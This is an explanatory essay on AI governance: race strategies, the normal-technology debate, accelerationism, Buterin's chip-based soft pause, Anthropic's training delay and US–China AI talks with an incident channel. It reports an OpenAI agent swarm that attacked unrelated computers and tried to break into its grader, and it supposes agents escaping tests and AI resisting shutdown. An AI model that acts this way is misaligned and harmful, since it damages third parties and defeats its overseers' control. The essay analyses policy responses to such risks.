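Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for an American lead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence by the end of the 2020s and thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He feared that a dictatorship that built it first might never lose power. He argued that a country could stop for safety work if it was two years ahead of its rival, but not if it was only two months ahead. He therefore wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from spies and build superintelligence first, through a government-led project with its allies.

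Aschenbrenner wanted an arrangement with China, but only once the American lead was beyond doubt. He thought a treaty between near equals would collapse, because either side could abandon it and gain a decisive advantage within months. From a clear lead, he thought, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting rules against the spread of superintelligence.

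Formal race models give this argument mixed support. A bigger lead leaves more room for precautions, but in one model it reduces the danger only if the rival gives up.

American policy has adopted much of the language. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race* and aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In December, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States (Chhabra 2025). Within a week, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its better chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. A strategy of winning first requires the government to keep putting its lead ahead of its other goals, such as selling chips.

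In a policy paper on AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead is in, how long it has to last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

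Supporters can answer that a lead is useful because it gives the winner time to solve the control problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States used its whole lead for safety work, it would usually gain less than a year and would finish level with China. Export controls could lengthen the lead, but they would have to do so before the dangerous systems arrived.

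China's likely reaction is another difficulty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that slows both countries. Aschenbrenner would also negotiate from American strength, but only once the race was effectively over. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, waiting is harmful because the competition has already impeded progress towards an international framework for safe AI.

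### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both the race and the proposed halt rest on a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which had far-reaching effects but took decades to spread. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. Likewise, they argue, a better AI model changes little until companies have built products around it and people have learned to use them. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

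Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater intelligence would automatically give a machine power over people. Organisations already control things they don't fully understand. They can limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it, and install fail-safes that work even if its goals are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

They use this to argue against *non-proliferation*, meaning any policy that keeps powerful AI in a few hands. They think it would be very hard to enforce, because the methods are widely known and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A government would need intrusive powers to enforce it. The policy could also make the world more fragile, since society would depend on a few developers never having a model stolen, and everyone else would have no practice defending against one.

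Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it wherever the AI came from. They would put defences outside the model. In fraud, for example, an AI asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a criminal, but the email provider and the recipient's bank have far more. Other measures include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and using AI to find software flaws before attackers do. None of these measures requires a world authority, and most would be worth having even if AI never became very dangerous.

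In July 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, published a reply called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that people were adopting AI much faster than they had adopted earlier inventions, often without asking their employers. More importantly, it argued that an AI company could use its own systems to automate its research, and could do so just as quickly even if hospitals and banks took twenty years to adopt AI.

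The two sides disagreed less than their titles implied. In a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* that November, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Their remaining disagreement was largely about when, if ever, strong AGI would arrive.

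Events in 2026 supported the forecasters on the pace of research. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now wrote most of the leading AI companies' code. In September he reported that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. This does not show that the rest of the economy will change quickly.

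In an accident that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their assigned task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, so a defender of resilience can count the accident as a failure that society absorbed and learned from. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could recover even from that, but resilience cannot help with a disaster that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that evidence for such disasters is too speculative to justify policies that would make ordinary disasters worse.

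### The accelerationists

The extropians of the 1990s had wanted technology to advance without central control, and several later movements adopted parts of their argument. The investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Citing Hayek, he argued that no planner could know enough to run an economy, and that markets were the best way to discover new technologies. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the ideas he said his enemies used to demoralise people.

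Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had dismissed the fear of extinction as a category error, arguing that AI is a computer program and has no evolved drive to survive. This doesn't address the researchers' concern, because a system without such a drive could still resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. Andreessen thought the greatest danger was that China would achieve global dominance in AI, and he wants another country to win instead. His position differs from that of the young Max More, who had hoped that nation-states would eventually dissolve.

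*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos and later started a chip company called Extropic. The founding essays claim that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, so the universe has something like a direction, towards more intelligence, and people should help it along. This stretches the idea of spontaneous order from markets to physics. It also faces a difficulty that the extropians debated in 1996. Something unplanned, such as an epidemic that grows by capturing energy, need not be good.

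E/acc differs most from the extropians over who should benefit. The extropians wanted to live for centuries themselves, while the e/acc founders professed no particular loyalty to biological life, so they need not see a future in which machines replaced people as a failure. They argue, more practically, that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, and that regulation would destroy this balance by leaving AI to a few companies and governments. Competition can restrain an actor that abuses its power, but it may also push every competitor to take more risks.

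In a 2023 study of existential risk and global governance, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, concludes that controlling AI worldwide would be unworkable and would create serious dangers of its own. The proposals he examines include Bostrom's imagined system of universal surveillance. He argues that hostile governments would evade the rules, and that the authority needed to stop them could become a tyranny. He recommends continuing dialogue between countries, professional standards and soft law, backed by existing courts and regulators.

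The AI summits are a problem for this recommendation, because the companies kept control over how to interpret their voluntary commitments. Thierer could reply that treaties also fail and that voluntary standards at least adapt quickly. His objections apply more strongly to an agency that oversees all AI than to a narrow rule about the largest training runs.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, considers world government a danger comparable to extinction. He was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute and does not dismiss the risks of AI. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said that the usual political answer to existential risks is a world government, and that an Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety". This resembles Bryan Caplan's argument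 that exaggerated warnings of doom could produce a permanent tyranny. Douthat asked whether Thiel's investments in surveillance and military technology might equip such a ruler, and Thiel denied that he was doing this. He wants to avoid both extinction and a world state but has said little about how anyone would stop a dangerous AI project without one.

| Position | What it keeps from the extropians | What it drops |
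|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Planners know too little; delay kills; restraint hands the lead to the unscrupulous | Distrust of nation-states; planning for technology that could kill everyone |
| Effective accelerationism | Spontaneous order | The priority of living people |
| Thierer | Planners know too little; a strong authority is itself a danger | Private law and the hope of replacing the state |
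| Thiel | Fear of stagnation and of a strong authority | Distance from armies and intelligence agencies |
| Buterin | Decentralised defence; distrust of concentrated power | The belief that faster progress is generally safer |

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My Techno-Optimism* in November 2023, partly in response to Andreessen. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but made an exception for superintelligent AI, because it could replace humans as the most capable minds on the planet. He put the chance of doom from AI at around 10%.

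Buterin's alternative, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves. He reasons that people can live freely without a strong ruler when defence is easy, as the Swiss did behind their mountains, but end up in constant conflict or under someone's protection when attack is easy. He therefore wants better air filtration, faster vaccines, more secure software and tools for checking information. The idea revives Drexler's active shields and the differential technological development that Bostrom proposed in 2002, but relies more on independent builders than on governments.

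General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly. A system that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders benefit only if they find and fix the flaws first. A superintelligence might also defeat defences designed by weaker minds. Buterin suggested a fallback for this problem in January 2025. He would first make users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it causes. If liability proved too weak, governments could prepare a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

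The pause would work through the chips. Each large AI machine would contain a secure component that needed new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any of the three withheld its signature, the machines would stop. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's computers and leave another's running. The proposal is a global off switch from a thinker who distrusts central power, although he gave it only one function and divided control of it.

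Buterin's switch would need new hardware in most of the world's data centres. It would also need chips that a determined government could not modify, which engineers have not yet built. Countries would have to agree on the three bodies, so his fallback would still require an international agreement.

### Anthropic's six weeks

A company could also slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay revealing that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. According to the excerpt in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment,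 meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that when the AI Futures Project put a six-week delay into its model of AI progress, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

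The figure is small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff and AI agents could keep looking for better methods to use in the run when it began in January. The estimate depends on a model of something that has never happened, so its exact size is unreliable. The reason for expecting a small figure is more reliable, because pausing one stage of development delays the final date only to the extent that this stage was limiting overall progress.

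Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment that affects research directly. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. He proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled both periods on the assumption that developers would keep observing them as AI took over more of the research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI):

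| Waiting period | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A waiting period delays progress more than a single postponement does because it applies again to each new AI model. The gain is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that either is right because they come from the same underlying model. Both fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

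A stricter company could do more, but even if Anthropic stopped all its research, dangerous AI would arrive when the next developer built it. Any group that stops can therefore gain at most the time until the first outsider catches up. By Amodei's figures, that is rarely more than a few months for one leading American company, or 6 to 12 months for all of them together. MIRI's estimate for an American halt is similar. Outsiders might take longer if they depended on copying the leader, or if they chose to slow down as well.

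Amodei relies on that last possibility. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, a company adopts a good practice and attracts talented staff because of it, which gives competitors a reason to copy it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This could plausibly spread a practice that demands little of a company, such as publishing a safety report, but it is less clear that it would spread one whose main effect is to let competitors get ahead.

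In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence at the same time, which encourages its competitors to race too. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026) raised the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland thinks the waiting period is too short but worth having, partly because it lets a company practise a technique that governments might later require.

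### The coordination Amodei asks for

In both essays, Amodei asks for much more than voluntary restraint. The September essay sets out three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that outsiders could check its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because it needed nobody else's consent.

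The November essay focuses on American law. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments and testing, permanent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. These proposals partly answer Karpf (2026), who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A legal speed limit would apply to every American developer, and none could gain by ignoring it. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down.

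The essays are least settled on China. The Decoder read Amodei's essay of June 2026 as presenting cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls against autocracies. By September he had made coordination with authoritarian governments a step in his plan. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called for the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Safety cooperation and export controls are compatible if both countries fear an accident more than falling behind, but they conflict if China sees the controls as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent, which is the problem Salib identified.

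Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. He reads the November essay as implying that domestic measures could make the risk very small, but he thinks this would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down. His fallback is therefore a national lead, which is the policy Aschenbrenner wanted from the start.

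Many people inside the companies also describe the problem as a collective one. According to their July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His estimate of how close its competitors are implies that they would catch up within a few months.

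## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and develop most of the leading models, so most proposals to limit the most powerful AI need both governments to take part. The United States has far more of this computing power than China, which makes it hard to define a fair bargain. Freezing each country's computing power at its present level would keep China at a fifth of the American total, while equal limits would end the American advantage.

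By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what either country could build.

### Earlier talks, official and unofficial

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their delegations met once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses of AI, and the delegations were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House (later of Anthropic) and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

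Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies had only supporting roles. The meeting produced no joint statement, and Biden left office without a second round.

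Biden and Xi agreed at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It required little change from either country, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision. It didn't cover AI that warns of an incoming attack or advises the person who decides, and it included no way for either country to verify the other's compliance.

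Unofficial meetings have gone further. Leading scientists from China and the West have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Scientists can agree on such rules more easily than governments because their agreements aren't binding. Their meetings can still give officials wording that experts in both countries have already accepted.

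*Track 1.5* dialogues are diplomatic meetings between officials and people outside government. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, the third in a series that began in 2023. AI was on the agenda. Chinese agencies and think tanks took part, along with Americans from organisations such as the Asia Society.

### How AI reached the September summit

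Official talks restarted after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records. This time the trade negotiators took charge because, according to an analysis from Fudan University, they already met often and had a fairly stable working relationship. The analysis predicted that their leading role would tilt the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

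Fear of an AI disaster then made the subject more urgent. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers outside its assigned task. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned in protest over risks he considered reckless, and one of the company's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes both events and reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each announced some slowing of their companies' work that month. By the middle of September, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

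According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators instead thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The two explanations could both be true, since a government can fear an accident and a rival at the same time. But the Chinese explanation flatters China, and the commentators showed no inside knowledge of American motives.

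Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would oversee the American side. Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York just before the summit. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026) gives both accounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

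In public, Trump sounded much less interested. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before receiving Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Xi, standing beside him, then called for AI development that is "always under human control".

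Roytburg reads this as a gap between the administration's public stance and its private diplomacy. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a promise to report accidents doesn't require either country to give up models, chips or training runs.

The day before, Amodei had suggested a different sequence of steps to the UN Security Council. He wanted countries to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and finally set up a global alert system. The United States and China started with a two-country version of the alert system. This was probably the easiest step for them, since it required no inspectors and no agreement on what to forbid.

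### Two texts for one agreement

The two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its wording on AI appears in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh item.

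| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | No such agreement in the list |

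The two versions match closely except for the name, which is good evidence that the dialogue and the channel were real commitments. The agreement on terminology is more doubtful, because CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes it only to the White House. The Chinese-language list in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

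The difference hardly matters while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it could matter a great deal in a binding agreement. An "SI incident" in the White House's sense could be any fault in a chatbot, whereas an accident with what treaty advocates call superintelligence might kill everyone. The American name also makes the dialogue sound like a negotiation over the machines that treaty advocates want to ban. Neither list includes a ban or any other limit on development.

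China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little beyond the list afterwards. He said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Misuse is a natural subject for cooperation because terrorists with AI could attack either country, but it is a different problem from an AI system that escapes everyone's control.

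Analysts expected modest results. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw more promise in the working-level contacts, which might make the relationship depend less on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The article also reports that the two militaries planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

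### What an incident channel needs

Suppose that agents built by a Chinese company escape from a test and attack the computers of American hospitals. For the channel to work, the company has to notice and tell its government, and an official in Beijing has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. Someone in Washington then has to receive the message at any hour, believe it, and reach the people who can disconnect the hospitals.

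An arrangement for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents first needs a threshold for reporting. If the threshold is too low, important alerts will be lost among reports of routine faults, and if it is too high, the warning will come after the damage. The governments could define it by specific events, such as an AI system running on foreign computers outside its developer's control or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of incident would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

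The channel also needs staff who understand the technology and have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that each country needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds, weigh economic interests against security, and authorise a response. It warns that without such agencies, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". In the United States, the technical experts work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the Treasury leads the talks with China.

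Finally, the governments have to decide what happens after an alert. The system's country of origin might have to shut it down, hand over technical details or help with repairs. Such help can be important. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence. Roytburg reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

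Even with a well-designed channel, a government has reasons to stay silent. By sending an alert, it admits that one of its companies, or its own army, has lost control of an AI system, and it may reveal to a close rival how advanced that system is. Governments are least likely to send alerts about secret military projects, although an accident in one could be among the most dangerous.

The September texts also cover only incidents, and do not provide for the advance notice of major training runs that MIRI proposed as an early step towards a treaty.

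### How Cold War hotlines compare

Some observers have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was really a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the area were going to the ship's aid. The United States or China could similarly use an AI channel to explain that a cyberattack was an accident.

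On paper, the US–China channel is at roughly the stage the US–Soviet hotline had reached in 1963, when neither country had a duty to report anything over it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987, 24 years after the hotline was set up, they agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging such notices.

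AI incidents are also harder to define than nuclear explosions. Engineers may need weeks to work out whether an AI system has broken its instructions, a criminal has misused it, or a foreign government has directed it. A communications link is useful only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

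### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two countries exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would also help the incident channel, since both sides would have a similar idea of what a dangerous model can do.

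Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention military AI, shared testing methods or the incident channel, or indicate whether the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place.

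Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry recorded him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no specific safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches, but they differ more over global rules than over bilateral cooperation, which both supported in some form.

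The most concrete claim came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the promise from the same interview: humans must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions", and neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

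The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the other two would probably allow it. None of them defines "involved", so the word applies both to an officer who spends an hour examining a plan and to one who approves a hundred targets a minute because the software recommends them. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

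The understanding is therefore less firm than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing. Bessent was on the trip and may well have described the conversation accurately, but he spoke only for the United States. China could later deny having promised anything, or define "major" as it liked. If both armies kept the promise, it would lower the risk that a machine's mistake starts a war, but not the risk that a company or an army loses control of a superintelligence while building it.

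### Chips as an obstacle and a bargaining tool

In September, Xi made looser American controls on AI chips one of his main requests. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip that China could buy under licence, a limit that Bessent credited to Trump's "very firm line".

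Bessent saw no conflict between these limits and the military understanding. He argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials are unlikely to agree. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

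Because trade officials run the AI talks, the United States could in principle also offer to loosen the chip controls in return for inspections or limits on training. Brookings lists the link to chip controls among the questions the talks have to settle, along with open models and China's access to American models.

But the offer may be losing its value. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and said China was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". The Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expected tighter controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If the companies succeed, the United States will lose a bargaining tool, and inspectors will need China's help to count the chips its factories make.

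The AI talks are also at risk simply because they depend on the rest of the relationship. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the leaders expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that decisions on tariff cuts and the trade truce appear to fall to the Miami meeting. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapses, China could suspend the AI dialogue in response, as it suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.
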